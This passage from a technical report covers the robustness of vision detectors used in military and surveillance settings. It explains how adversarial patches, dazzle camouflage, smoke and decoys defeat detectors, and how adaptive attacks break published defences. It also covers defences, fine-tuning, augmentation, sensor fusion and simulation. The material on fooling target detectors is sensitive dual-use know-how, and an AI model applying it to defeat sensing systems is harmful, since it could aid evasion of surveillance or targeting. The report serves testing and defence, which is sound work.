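An attack that fools a model in some frames may not fool the whole system. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. To hide a sign, an attack must therefore succeed at every moment when the system could detect the sign. If an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each of 20 independent moments, it has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of hiding it at all of them. Real frames resemble each other, so the true chance would be higher. The same memory could help an attacker create a false sign, since one mistaken detection might be enough.

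### How distance and blur weaken patches

A patch works through its pattern, and a camera can't record a pattern finer than its pixels. Shrestha and colleagues calculate the number of pattern elements that fall within one image pixel as

ρ = R·g/s

where R is the number of elements across the patch, s is its width and g is the ground sample distance. A 2 m patch with 256 elements has a ρ of about 7 at 5.6 cm per pixel, so each pixel averages about seven elements in each direction and the fine detail disappears.

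The table shows their simulated results for SegFormer-B0 with the camera almost directly overhead. The simulated camera's altitude and focal length determine the pixel widths.

| Altitude | Width of the patch in the image | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 19–30 m | 47–75 pixels | 69% |
| 30–40 m | 36–47 pixels | 18% |
| 40–50 m | 28–36 pixels | 7% |
| 50–63 m | 23–28 pixels | 4% |

The patch's success rate also fell as the viewing angle moved away from vertical, from 29% within 10 degrees to zero beyond 60 degrees. A 2 m patch is 29 pixels wide in the example camera's image at 1 km and 10 pixels wide at 3 km, so this patch would probably have little effect at those distances. A coarser pattern might work from farther away, but the size of the roof limits the size of the pattern.

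Distance and haze also make the detector less confident, which helps the attacker. In successful attacks that Shrestha and colleagues illustrate, the detector's confidence fell from between 0.57 and 0.90 to between 0.42 and 0.49, below the detection threshold of 0.50. A vehicle in haze might start at 0.55, and then a drop of slightly more than 0.05 would hide it. Testers should therefore test patches and degradations together, with a plain patch of the same size as a control in each condition.

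### Camouflage, smoke and decoys

The same test should include ordinary concealment, such as a net or a coat of paint, because it is cheap, needs no knowledge of the model and often fools people too. An optimised patch is a concern mainly if it causes more errors than these methods do.

Some paint schemes are now aimed at vision models. Chapple's *Zebra Trucks* reported in June 2026 that Russian forces in Ukraine were painting military vehicles in vivid patterns like the dazzle camouflage of the First World War. Todd Humphreys, quoted in RNL's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), explains that the stripes make the vehicles out-of-distribution, meaning they no longer look like the classifier's training images. He expects any one scheme to have a "brief shelf life", because developers can retrain the classifier on thousands of images of striped vehicles. The other side can then repaint.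 RNL gives no detection rates, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Testers can keep some paint schemes out of training and score the detector on those alone. They can also measure, after a new scheme appears, how many new images and how many days it takes to recover the lost performance.

Camouflage that changes colour would make the average even less useful. *In Arctic, US Army researchers test camo that could adapt* (Seck, 2026) describes trials inspired by Arctic foxes, which are white in winter and brown in summer. Suppose a detector finds 90% of vehicles whose colour doesn't match the ground and 50% of those whose colour does. If fixed paint matches half the time, the detector finds 70% overall. If adaptive camouflage always matches, the same detector finds only 50%. Testers should therefore score matched and unmatched vehicles separately. They should also test with blur, which did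 the most damage to models for camouflaged animals in COD10K-C.

Smoke resembles dense, local haze, but its transmission depends on the wavelength, so testers should measure transmission separately for each sensor. Szondy (2026) reports in *New Army smokescreen disables radar tracking, infrared and more* that the US Army is testing a screen meant to block sight, night vision, infrared and radar together. In one trial, the Army released 13.6 kg of coated fibres to disrupt radar. If a single screen can block every sensor, a system can't rely on radar when its camera is blocked.

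Decoys affect precision more than recall. If a detector finds nine of ten real trucks and also reports eight of ten inflatable ones, its recall is still 90%, but its precision is only 9/17, or 53%. A test set without decoys would not reveal this loss of precision. Spartanat's *testing of new camouflage systems* (2026) describes trials in summer 2025 in which the Swiss procurement office armasuisse tested camouflage suits, nets, tents, vehicles and inflatable decoys against drones, radar and thermal cameras. Trials like these could also supply images for testing detectors, especially if the crews photograph each vehicle in the same place with and without its camouflage.

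### Defences and what they cost

Adversarial training runs an attack such as PGD on each training image and trains the model on the result. With ten attack steps, each image needs about 11 gradient calculations instead of one. This training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images, as it did for the ResNet-50 models that Taori and colleagues compared. The protection applies mainly to the kind of attack used in training, so a model trained against tiny changes to every pixel may still fail against a patch. *PBCAT* (2025) adapts the method to defend detectors against physical attacks.

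Some defences try to find the patch by searching for regions with unusually strong fine detail, which they then smooth, blank or fill in. This can also erase real markings or cargo. Shrestha and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that printable patches may be harder to find this way because they contain less fine detail.

Masking can also guarantee that some detections survive any patch up to a chosen size. The system runs the detector many times, each time with a different part of the image covered. The masks are arranged so that at least one covers the whole patch, and the patch cannot hide a truck that the detector finds with that mask in place. The extra runs take time, and accepting detections from any of them can increase false alarms.

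Randomised smoothing gives a different guarantee, for classifiers. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that this answer can't change if the total change to the image is smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower bound on the probability of the most common answer, p_B is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the probit function from the previous section. The total change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

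With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 × 224 image, that allows a change of 0.64/√150,528 of the brightness range per value, or 0.42 of a grey level. The radius is also far too small to cover a patch. Changing 10 × 10 pixels by half the brightness range has an L2 norm of 0.5 × √300, or 8.7, which is more than 13 times R.

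Even this small guarantee requires very strong noise, with a σ of 0.5, which hides much of the detail in the image. Estimating the probabilities reliably can also take thousands of runs. The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, which may be wrong.

### Why many defences failed

Developers often test a new defence against existing attacks, but an opponent who knows about the defence can design an attack around it. Suppose a defence rounds the pixel values before the model sees them. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow and fails. But the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all 13 published defences they examined, using attacks tailored to each defence.

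A weak attack can also make an undefended model look robust. When Shrestha and colleagues attacked a segmentation model called UPerNet-Swin-T, their patch succeeded only 0.5% of the time, so the model's design seemed to make it nearly immune. But the optimiser's loss had risen when it should have fallen. After the researchers corrected the method, the success rate rose to 5.9%.

Testers should check that the optimisation is making progress and that allowing a larger change does more damage. A black-box attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one is another sign that the white-box attack isn't working properly.

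Shared tools make these checks easier to repeat, though they measure robustness and don't guarantee it. *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023) lists Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) among the relevant programmes of DARPA, the US military's research agency. GARD's public products include Armory, a testbed for running attacks and defences under the same conditions, and APRICOT, a collection of over 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. The programme also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which Hartnett and colleagues used to make their patches.

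### Robustness to attack and to natural damage

Training a model against attacks may not protect it from blur and noise. Laugros and colleagues compared networks trained on adversarial examples with networks trained on common perturbations such as noise, blur, rotation and partial occlusion. They conclude that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Their networks were small and learned only five groups of animals, so the result may not hold for current foundation models. Taori and colleagues' video-frame results, described in the previous section, show that adversarial training can also make a model less accurate on natural changes.

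A good score on corrupted images is not evidence that a model can resist attack, and adversarial training does not replace preparing it for bad weather.

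## Making a model more robust before and during use

Most developers start from a pretrained model, fine-tune it on their own images and then run it on a camera feed. They can make the model more robust at each step, but they can also make it less robust, especially by fine-tuning it on a small set of images.

### Choosing a pretrained model

A vision foundation model converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes what the image shows. A smaller network then uses the embedding to classify the image or find objects in it. If blur changes the embedding a lot, the smaller network is likely to make mistakes.

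In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in four models from OpenAI's CLIP family and two from Meta's DINOv2 family. DINOv2 is self-supervised, meaning it learned from images without captions or labels. The researchers applied nine kinds of edit, such as JPEG compression and blur, at several strengths. They then calculated the radius of the smallest ball containing the embeddings of all versions of an image. The radius is 0 if the edits leave the embedding unchanged and 1 in the worst case.

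They conclude that the models are generally not robust, though the loss of accuracy was often modest. A CLIP classifier fell from 68.4% on clean ImageNet photographs to 59.0% under glass blur, its worst case, but only to 67.3% when the contrast changed. A classifier built on the largest DINOv2 model fell from 86.6% to 82.2% under defocus blur, also its worst case. Neither family was steadier under every edit. For models of equal size, the radius under JPEG compression was 0.038 for DINOv2 and 0.084 for CLIP, while under defocus blur it was 0.146 for DINOv2 and 0.108 for CLIP. The better choice therefore depends on whether the system has a poor radio link or a lens that loses focus.

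Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to fine-tune the model to minimise the average of

−cos(f′(x), f′(P(x))) − λ cos(f(x), f′(x))

Here f is the original model, f′ is the new one, P(x) is an edited copy of image x, and cos is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. The first term pulls the embeddings of the clean and edited images together. A model could achieve that by giving every image the same embedding, so the second term keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones. The researchers tried this on one CLIP model with JPEG compression and 20,000 unlabelled photographs. Compression then changed the embeddings less, and accuracy on clean images barely changed. They did not show that the model classified compressed images more accurately.

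Newer self-supervised models are more robust. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an error score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, compared with 24.1 for DINOv2. A detector built on DINOv3 scored 66.4 mAP on COCO-O, the set of sketches, cartoons and bad-weather photographs, and the next best detector scored 64.0. The DINOv3 detector did about as well on ordinary COCO images (65.6). However, COCO-O's pictures come from the web, and a model pretrained on web images may have seen many like them. The backbone also has 7 billion parameters, which is too many for most drones. Smaller versions have as few as 21 million parameters, but developers would have to test their robustness separately.

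The network's design also affects robustness. Convolutional networks such as ResNet combine information from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while transformers compare patches from across the whole image. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP models on 18 types of military vehicle. A transformer and a ResNet of similar size both recognised 34.8% of the vehicles in clean images. The researchers then added simulated snow at levels ranging from no coverage to complete coverage. Averaged over all levels, the transformer kept 60.0% of its clean accuracy and the ResNet kept 38.2%.

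ResNet is an old design, though, and newer convolutional networks do better. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that a ConvNeXt scored 44.5% on ImageNet-C, while a transformer pretrained on the same two billion web images scored 43.0%.

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) studies open-vocabulary detectors, which find the objects named in a text prompt. The table shows some of the detectors' COCO scores on clean and pixelated images.

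| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | Pixelated mAP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World-L | Convolutional | 45.4 | 10.1 | 22% |
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet | 55.0 | 28.4 | 52% |
| GLIP-T | Small transformer | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| GLEE-Pro | Large transformer | 62.0 | 52.8 | 85% |

Detectors with similar backbones lost similar shares of their scores on degraded images, even when the rest of their designs differed. The share a detector retained was more strongly correlated with the size of the model (0.68) than with the size of its pretraining set (0.35). Scores fell most for small objects and only a little for images with one or two objects. A test set of large, isolated objects can therefore make a detector look far more robust than it would be in long-range surveillance.

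Larger models are not always more robust. Wang and colleagues found that large classifiers gained little robustness for the extra computation they needed, and in Liu and colleagues' tests the larger CLIP models were mostly less stable than the smaller ones. *REOBench* (2025) compared two sizes of two models for satellite and aerial images. The larger backbones lost less performance when classifying scenes but more when detecting objects or labelling pixels. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, all the detectors tested, whatever their design, seemed to fail completely on some fog and motion blur that took the scene's 3D layout into account.

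### Fine-tuning without losing robustness

Models often need fine-tuning to handle unusual images. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), fine-tuning raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model, from 4.6% to 91.1% on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras and from 16.3% to 72.7% on satellite images.

Fine-tuning on a small dataset can also reduce the robustness gained in pretraining. Hwang and colleagues took eight variants of ImageNet, including drawings, corrupted photographs and objects seen from odd angles. They fine-tuned a model on one variant, tested it on the other seven, and repeated this for each variant. The average accuracy of a transformer pretrained on two billion web images fell by 38.1 percentage points, from about 61% to 23%. A transformer of the same size pretrained on 14 million images, with heavy augmentation,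 lost 5.5 points.

Much of that collapse came from the training settings. The first model lost only 4.8 points when trained with a different optimiser and a much lower learning rate, which makes each training step smaller. Developers should therefore try gentler settings before giving up on a model. The table shows other methods' results with the original settings.

| Method | Average change for the web-pretrained model |
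|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | −38.1 points |
| Averaging the old and new weights | −21.6 |
| Penalising changes to weights that mattered before (EWC) | −12.5 |
| Training small added matrices only (LoRA) | −3.6 |
| Training the last layer only | −2.0 |

LoRA lost 52.5 points when the researchers used a classifier based on text labels, although it looks safe with the other classifier. EWC lost about 13 points with either one.

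Training only the last layer keeps the pretrained model intact, but results for robustness are mixed. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that this method gave the lowest accuracy on unfamiliar images, 61% compared with 73% for full fine-tuning. *Beyond Classification* (2026) tested detectors of dividing cells in tissue samples. Detectors with unchanged foundation models did slightly better than fully trained ones on unfamiliar samples, but worse on familiar ones.

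The military vehicle study helps explain the disagreement. Training only the last layer, on 16 images of each vehicle, raised accuracy on clean images from 55.6% to 88.0%, but the share of that accuracy the model kept in snow fell from 54% to 36%. Multiplying these figures gives an average accuracy in snow of 30% before training and 32% after. The model became much less robust by the relative measure, but slightly more accurate in snow on average. Because its lead over the original was large on clean images but small on average in snow, it was probably worse than the original in heavy snow. A fully fine-tuned model kept 44.5% of its clean accuracy in snow.

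Fine-tuning can also make detectors worse at detecting objects outside their new list of classes. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned detectors on narrow datasets, one of which had 247 images. For one detector, average precision on everyday objects missing from the new list fell from 55.6 to 7.2. It still placed a box on 78% of those objects, down from 98%, so its ability to classify them declined more than its ability to locate them. An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because it contains only the listed classes. For a vehicle that has to avoid unexpected obstacles, the lost boxes are the more serious problem.

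Their repair, which needs no further training, replaces each weight and each stored normalisation statistic (explained below) with 75% of its fine-tuned value plus 25% of its pretrained value. This recovered some of the lost boxes in every case they tried and lowered accuracy on the new task by at most 2.5 points. They tested it on missing classes, not on degraded images.

The fine-tuning images should also match the intended viewpoint. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 frames of unpublished military footage. Fine-tuning on civilian drone images improved detection from the air but harmed it from the ground. The best detector, a transformer called RT-DETR, reached an average precision of nearly 30. All the aerial footage came from France and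 all the ground footage from Norway, so place and weather may explain part of the contrast. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military systems still need military training images.

### Training on altered images

Augmentation means altering training images at random so that the model learns to ignore the changes. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, works as follows:

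1. Make three copies of an image and apply one to three random operations to each, such as rotating it or reducing the number of grey levels.
2. Average the copies with random weights.
3. Blend the result with the original in a random proportion.
4. Repeat the process to get a second mixed image.
5. Train the model to label the original correctly and to give similar predictions for all three images.

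Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 in the original and 120, 80 and 160 in the copies. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 116. If the blend is 60% original, the final value is 106.4. Blending in the original keeps the image recognisable even when one copy is badly distorted. Finally, AugMix adds a penalty for disagreement between the three predictions, so each training image needs three passes through the network.

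DeepAugment instead sends images through an image-processing network with scrambled internal values, which produces strange but still recognisable pictures. These are the developers' reported scores for both methods, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

| Training | mCE |
|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 |
| AugMix | 65.3 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 |
| Both | 53.6 |

Augmentation can improve robustness more than a large increase in training data. In Hwang and colleagues' comparison, a transformer pretrained on 14 million images scored 58.3% on ImageNet-C. A version trained with heavy augmentation and regularisation scored 66.5%, while the model pretrained on two billion images scored 63.0%. Hwang and colleagues note that the augmentations included some of the test corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast. But accuracy also rose from 42.5% to 48.4% on ObjectNet, which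 has no added corruptions.

Other methods change an image's style while keeping its layout. Fourier mixing splits two images into wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position), then combines the mixed amplitudes of both images with the phases of one. Outlines depend mostly on phase, so objects stay in place and the box labels used to train a detector remain correct.

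MixStyle makes a similar change inside the network. For each channel of internal features, it replaces the mean and standard deviation with a random mixture of the values from two images. Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 for a clear image, and a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1 for a foggy one. An equal mixture has a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 2.5. A value of 14 in the clear image, one standard deviation above the mean, becomes 17.5. This shifts and rescales the channel's values, much like adjusting an image's brightness and contrast, but preserves their pattern.

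MixStyle can do little if all the training images look alike. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe an alternative by Fan and colleagues, who multiply the means and standard deviations by random factors. Applying this to the first few layers gave significantly better detection on unfamiliar images. Pathak and colleagues likewise found that noise did most of its damage in the early layers.

Hofmeijer and colleagues note that few augmentation methods were designed for detectors. AugMix blends altered copies of an image, so if one copy shifts a truck to the left, the blend contains a faint second truck outside the labelled box. Random erasing, which blanks part of an image to imitate occlusion, can remove a distant vehicle entirely but leave its label in place. Developers can check for these errors by drawing the labelled boxes on a sample of augmented images and inspecting them by eye.

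### Cleaning the image before recognition

Dehazing, denoising, low-light enhancement and super-resolution can make an image look better to people, but none of them can recover information that never reached the sensor. Restoring the contrast lost to haze also amplifies the noise by the same factor.

Cleaning can still help a detector trained only on clear images, because it brings brightness and contrast back into the range of the training images, but the gain is often small. Pei and colleagues tested dehazing methods with image classifiers in 2018 and found that the methods improved accuracy little and sometimes reduced it. Becker and colleagues make the same general point about image quality and detection.

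Training the cleaning step together with the detector works better than training it separately. Liu, Ren and colleagues did this in IA-YOLO (2022), where a small network adjusts the settings for each image on filters that remove haze, correct colours and sharpen edges. The only training signal is the detector's error, so the network learns settings that help detection, whether or not the picture looks good. The researchers reported that this improved detection on real foggy street scenes.

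| Method | mAP50 |
|---|---|
| Detector trained on clear images | 28.8 |
| Same detector after either of two dehazing methods | 30.2 and 31.4 |
| Detector trained on clear and artificially fogged images | 30.8 |
| Filters and detector trained together | 37.1 |

Dehazing images in a separate step did about as well as adding artificial fog to the training images. Such augmentation adds no processing when the system is running, so it makes sense for developers to try it first.

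Super-resolution adds pixels to an image and estimates their values. Shermeyer and Van Etten tested it on satellite images in 2019, retraining the detectors on the enlarged images. Going from 30 cm to 15 cm per pixel improved mean average precision (mAP) by 13 to 36%, but the benefit was smaller for coarser images. The added detail is a guess based on other images, so a blurred vehicle may look like the wrong model. Operators who identify objects should also be able to see the original image.

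### Adapting to incoming images

Many convolutional networks normalise their internal features by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, both stored during training. Fog changes the features, so the stored statistics no longer match them. The simplest form of test-time adaptation replaces these statistics with ones computed from the incoming images, which requires no labels. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues reported that this lowered a ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 62.2. It also lowered the mCE of the model trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment from 53.6 to 45.4, so combining adaptation with augmentation worked better than either alone.

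Statistics from a few images are unreliable, so Schneider and colleagues mix them with the stored ones:

mean = (N × stored mean + n × new mean) / (N + n)

where n is the number of new images and N sets how much to trust the stored value. With N = 16 and n = 4, the stored mean gets 80% of the weight.

If nearly all the new images show the same thing, recomputing the normalisation statistics from them can remove the evidence for it. Suppose one feature is 1 when a truck is present and 0 otherwise, and one training image in ten shows a truck. The stored mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a truck gives a normalised value of 3. If the camera then watches a convoy, nearly every new image has a value of 1. The new mean is close to 1, so the normalised value for a truck drops to about 0. Mixing in the stored statistics reduces this effect but does not remove it.

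Bui and colleagues found another drawback when they re-estimated a fine-tuned detector's statistics on images from the new setting. Accuracy on the listed classes hardly changed, but the detector placed boxes on 2.2 to 4.8 percentage points fewer of the unlisted objects than it did with their repair. Most transformers calculate these statistics separately for each image, so they have no stored values to replace.

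A stronger method also updates some of the model's weights. Tent, from 2021, adjusts them to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ p log p, which is lower when the predictions are more certain. A prediction of 60% truck and 40% car has an entropy of 0.67, while one of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.06. This helps if the model's first predictions are mostly right, but if they are wrong, the updates make it more confident in its mistakes. The model can also reach very low entropy by giving every image the same label.

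The damage can build up. In 2023, Press and colleagues ran adaptation methods on long streams of changing corruptions, and all but one eventually did worse than a model that never adapted. Resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals worked as well or better. Niu and colleagues found in the same year that small batches, mixed conditions and uneven classes made adaptation unstable, and that networks without stored statistics coped better. A cautious design would run an unchanged copy alongside the adapted model and reset the adapted model when their detections start to diverge. Testers should also try the method on a realistic video stream, because shuffled test images hide these failures.

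Diffusion-Driven Adaptation, which Gao and colleagues published in 2023, changes the input image rather than the classifier. It adds noise to the degraded image, which hides some of the damage, and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into images step by step. At each step, it keeps the image's broad structure close to that of the input. The method then runs the classifier on both the original and the new version and combines the predictions. At the highest severity of ImageNet-C, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from about 19% to 30%.

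The method processes each image separately, so batch size and order don't matter. But the generator must run many times per image, which is too slow for most live video. It may also redraw or erase a vehicle a few pixels wide, because the image's broad structure contains little information about such a small object.

The regenerated pictures also differ slightly from the photographs on which the classifier was trained. Guo and colleagues proposed synthetic-domain alignment in 2024 to address this. They generate labelled images, pass them through the same noising and denoising process, and fine-tune the classifier on the results, so that it is trained on the same kind of picture it later receives in use.

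### Adding a second sensor

When almost no light from an object reaches the camera, a better model can't help much, but another sensor might. A thermal camera works in darkness, radar penetrates most fog, and lidar measures distance with laser pulses.

The rule for combining detections from different sensors determines how much a system can detect when one sensor fails. Suppose a colour camera finds 80% of vehicles and a thermal camera 70%, and their misses are independent. A system that accepts a detection from either camera finds 94%, but it has the false alarms of both. A system that requires both cameras to agree finds only 56%. If the colour camera fails, the either-camera system finds 70% and the system that requires both finds nothing. Misses are rarely independent in practice, since a tree or a thick smokescreen can block both cameras.

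Most recent systems combine the sensors' features inside one network, which can use evidence too weak for detection by either sensor alone, but the network may come to depend on one sensor. Some designs used lidar points to select which parts of the camera image to process, so they could miss a clearly visible car when the lidar failed. BEVFusion, which Liang and colleagues presented in 2022, processes camera and lidar data separately before combining them. In tests with simulated lidar faults, it beat earlier methods by 15.7 to 28.9 points of mean average precision.

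Bijelic and colleagues, who made the *Seeing Through Fog* dataset, give more weight to the parts of each sensor's data that contain more variation, so a patch of uniform white fog gets little weight. Developers can also blank one sensor at random during training so that the network learns to work with the other. Testers should try frozen and delayed data as well as blank data, since a camera that keeps repeating its last frame may still produce normal-looking images.

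The sensors also have to line up. An error of 0.1 degrees between two cameras shifts an object by about 25 pixels in the example camera's image. A vehicle at 3 km is only 34 pixels wide, so the two views of it would overlap with an IoU of only 0.15. Vibration and temperature changes can cause such errors, so crews need to repeat the alignment in the field.

### Matching the remedy to the degradation

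The table lists remedies to try first for each type of degradation. Some of the matches are judgements based on how the damage arises, so developers should test the model with and without each remedy on real images. The previous section covers remedies against deliberate attacks.

| Degradation | Try first | If that isn't enough | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze and fog | Training images with fog that thickens with distance | Dehazing trained with the detector, then radar | Amplified noise |
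| Darkness and sensor noise | Training images with the sensor's own noise | Thermal camera | Denoising that erases small objects |
| Motion or focus blur | Shorter exposure or better focus, and matching blur in training | A more robust backbone | Training on the wrong kind of blur |
| Rain and snow | Transformer or modern convolutional backbone, with augmentation | Second sensor | Fine-tuning that removes the backbone's advantage |
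| Compression and lost data | Training images from the same video encoder and bit rate | Fine-tuning for steadier embeddings | Failure when the encoder changes |
| Few pixels on the object | Longer lens or higher input resolution | Super-resolution with a retrained detector | Invented detail |
| Partly hidden objects | Random erasing in training | Second viewpoint | Erasing whole objects but keeping their labels |
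| Unfamiliar place or viewpoint | Gentle fine-tuning on images from a matching viewpoint | Mixing back some pretrained weights | Missing objects outside the new classes |
| Gradual change at a fixed camera | Updated normalisation statistics | Weight updates with regular resets | Collapse on one-sided streams |

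## Building simulated scenes and cameras

Many of the remedies in the previous section need training images with a particular kind of fog, blur or noise, and few developers have enough real ones. A simulator can supply them, but only with the effects that someone built into it, so users need to know what each kind of simulator leaves out.

### From a 3D model to a labelled image

Suppose a developer needs a picture of a 7 m truck, seen from the side at 1 km by the example camera. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool that makes images of factory parts, and much the same steps work for a truck.

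Simulating a truck starts with a 3D model, which has a mesh of small polygons for the truck's shape and a set of materials that determine how each surface reflects light. Models built from engineering drawings have the right shape but lack the dents, scratches and mud of a truck in service. Software can also create the surface from a single photograph, but it has to guess the side that the photograph doesn't show.

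The program then lays out the scene. SynthRender picks random positions for the objects and rejects any position where an object would overlap another or lie mostly outside the picture. It can then let the objects fall under simulated gravity until they come to rest. Without a step like this, a truck's wheels may float above the ground or sink into it.

Much of the light comes from a high-dynamic-range panorama, a 360-degree photograph that records the full range of brightness from deep shade to the sky. The program wraps this photograph around the scene, so the truck receives light from real surroundings.

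Next, the renderer calculates how much light reaches each pixel. SynthRender uses path tracing, which follows rays from the camera into the scene, bounces them off surfaces at random and averages the light collected along them. This gives realistic shadows and reflections, but also grain, which halves each time the number of rays quadruples. The grain comes from the calculation and doesn't behave like sensor noise, so developers should reduce it before they simulate the sensor.

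The labels come from the same scene data. A point's distance from the centre of the image, in pixels, is its sideways distance from the camera's line of sight divided by the ground sample distance. The ends of the truck are 3.5 m to either side of that line, so at 6.9 cm per pixel they are 50.7 pixels from the centre and the box is 101 pixels wide. The renderer also records which object each pixel shows. If the truck covers 3,000 pixels on its own and 2,100 with a tree in front, the tree hides 30% of it. The box should include the hidden part only if the boxes in the real images do.

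Automatic labels can be wrong. In *FogDrive*, Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) labelled vehicles in 133,000 simulated driving frames only if at least five points from a simulated laser scanner hit them. They compared the resulting bounding boxes with the simulator's record of which pixels showed vehicles. The boxes covered at least 99% of vehicles within about 40 m but only 87.8% overall, mostly because distant vehicles received too few laser points. Training on such labels could teach a detector to ignore small, distant vehicles, which matter most in surveillance.

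### Ways of making the image

The table compares the main methods. The ratings are rough, because the result depends heavily on the 3D models and the settings.

| Method | Control over geometry | Labels | Realism | Main cost | Typical defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving or robot simulator | Full | Exact if the labelling code is right | Moderate | Set-up and 3D models | Artificial surfaces, repeated vehicles |
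| Offline rendering | Full | Exact | High with good models | Modelling and rendering time | Scenes that are too clean |
| Pasting objects into photographs | Position and size, but not viewing angle | Exact if the cut-out is accurate | Real pixels in a false combination | Low | Hard edges, wrong lighting or size |
| Reconstruction from footage | Good near the recorded route | Need a separate step | Very high near the route | Recording and processing each place | Breakdown in new views, fixed lighting |
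| Text-to-image generation | Weak without a guide image | Need another model or a guide image | High at first glance | Fine-tuning and computing time | Wrong parts or proportions |
| Inpainting (filling in part of a photograph) | Position, but little control over pose | Approximate | High | Computing time | Objects that don't fit the scene |
| Image translation (such as day to night) | Copied from the original | Copied, but need checking | High | Computing time | Altered or missing objects |
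| Video world model | Approximate | Copied from the inputs, but need checking | High in single frames | Very large models | Objects that change shape or vanish |

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine, can repeat the same drive in different conditions. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) recorded the position of every vehicle and pedestrian in a clear-weather run, then replayed the run in fog, in rain and at night. The matched images tended to look unrealistic and CARLA had no snow, so the researchers used a diffusion model to add realism and snow. *RealDriveSim* (2025) also describes datasets made with CARLA as artificial-looking and lacking detail. A version of CARLA with new 3D models came out on Unreal Engine 5.5 in December 2024. *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025) added AI rendering to the older Unreal Engine 4 version.

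AirSim did a similar job for drones until Microsoft ended its development in December 2023. Codex Laboratories continued the code as Colosseum, and IAMAI Simulations open-sourced Project AirSim, a successor that Microsoft had begun. CARLA can also produce aerial views. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a set of drone images, uses a version of CARLA with source code modified to add heavier fog and another night setting.

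Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator, became open source with version 5.0 in August 2025, according to Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *NVIDIA Opens Portals to World of Robotics With New Omniverse Libraries* (2025). It offers the widest range of automatic labels of the systems Araya-Martinez and colleagues compared, but it depends on NVIDIA's large Omniverse platform. It is best suited to robots that have to move and react. For still pictures of vehicles, the free graphics program Blender is simpler, and the Dutch defence research institute TNO uses it to render military vehicles.

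Pasting is the method that takes the least work. The developer cuts a truck out of one photograph and pastes it into another, and the outline of the cut-out becomes the label. The truck must be the right size for its distance, and its light, blur and noise must match the new photograph. If a sharp truck is pasted into a blurred landscape, a detector can learn to look for the sharp edge rather than the truck.

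### Scenes reconstructed from footage

Reconstruction avoids most of the modelling work by building a scene from photographs taken at many angles. A neural radiance field represents the scene as a network that gives the colour and density at any point in space, while Gaussian splatting represents it as many soft, coloured ellipsoids. In both methods, software adjusts the scene until pictures rendered from it match the photographs.

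Both also calculate a pixel by adding up what lies along its line of sight:

C = Σ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

where cᵢ and αᵢ are the colour and opacity of the i-th item, counting from the camera. If the nearest ellipsoid is 60% opaque and the next is 50% opaque, they supply 60% and 20% of the colour, and the remaining 20% comes from whatever is behind them. Splatting is popular in simulators because a graphics card can do this in real time.

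The software fits only the views in the photographs, so the picture gets worse as the camera moves away from them. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) gives this as a reason to use generative models for routes far from the original drive. The scene also keeps the lighting it was recorded in, so fog added to a scene recorded in bright sun will cover hard shadows that real fog would have softened.

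NVIDIA's NuRec software builds such scenes for use in Isaac Sim and CARLA. Rubloff reports in *NVIDIA Omniverse NuRec Reaches General Availability* that the company declared the software ready for production use at its 2026 conference. NVIDIA's Fixer tool repairs damaged views. As with super-resolution, the repaired detail is an estimate, so testers shouldn't use it to judge whether a detector can distinguish similar vehicles.

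### Images from generative models

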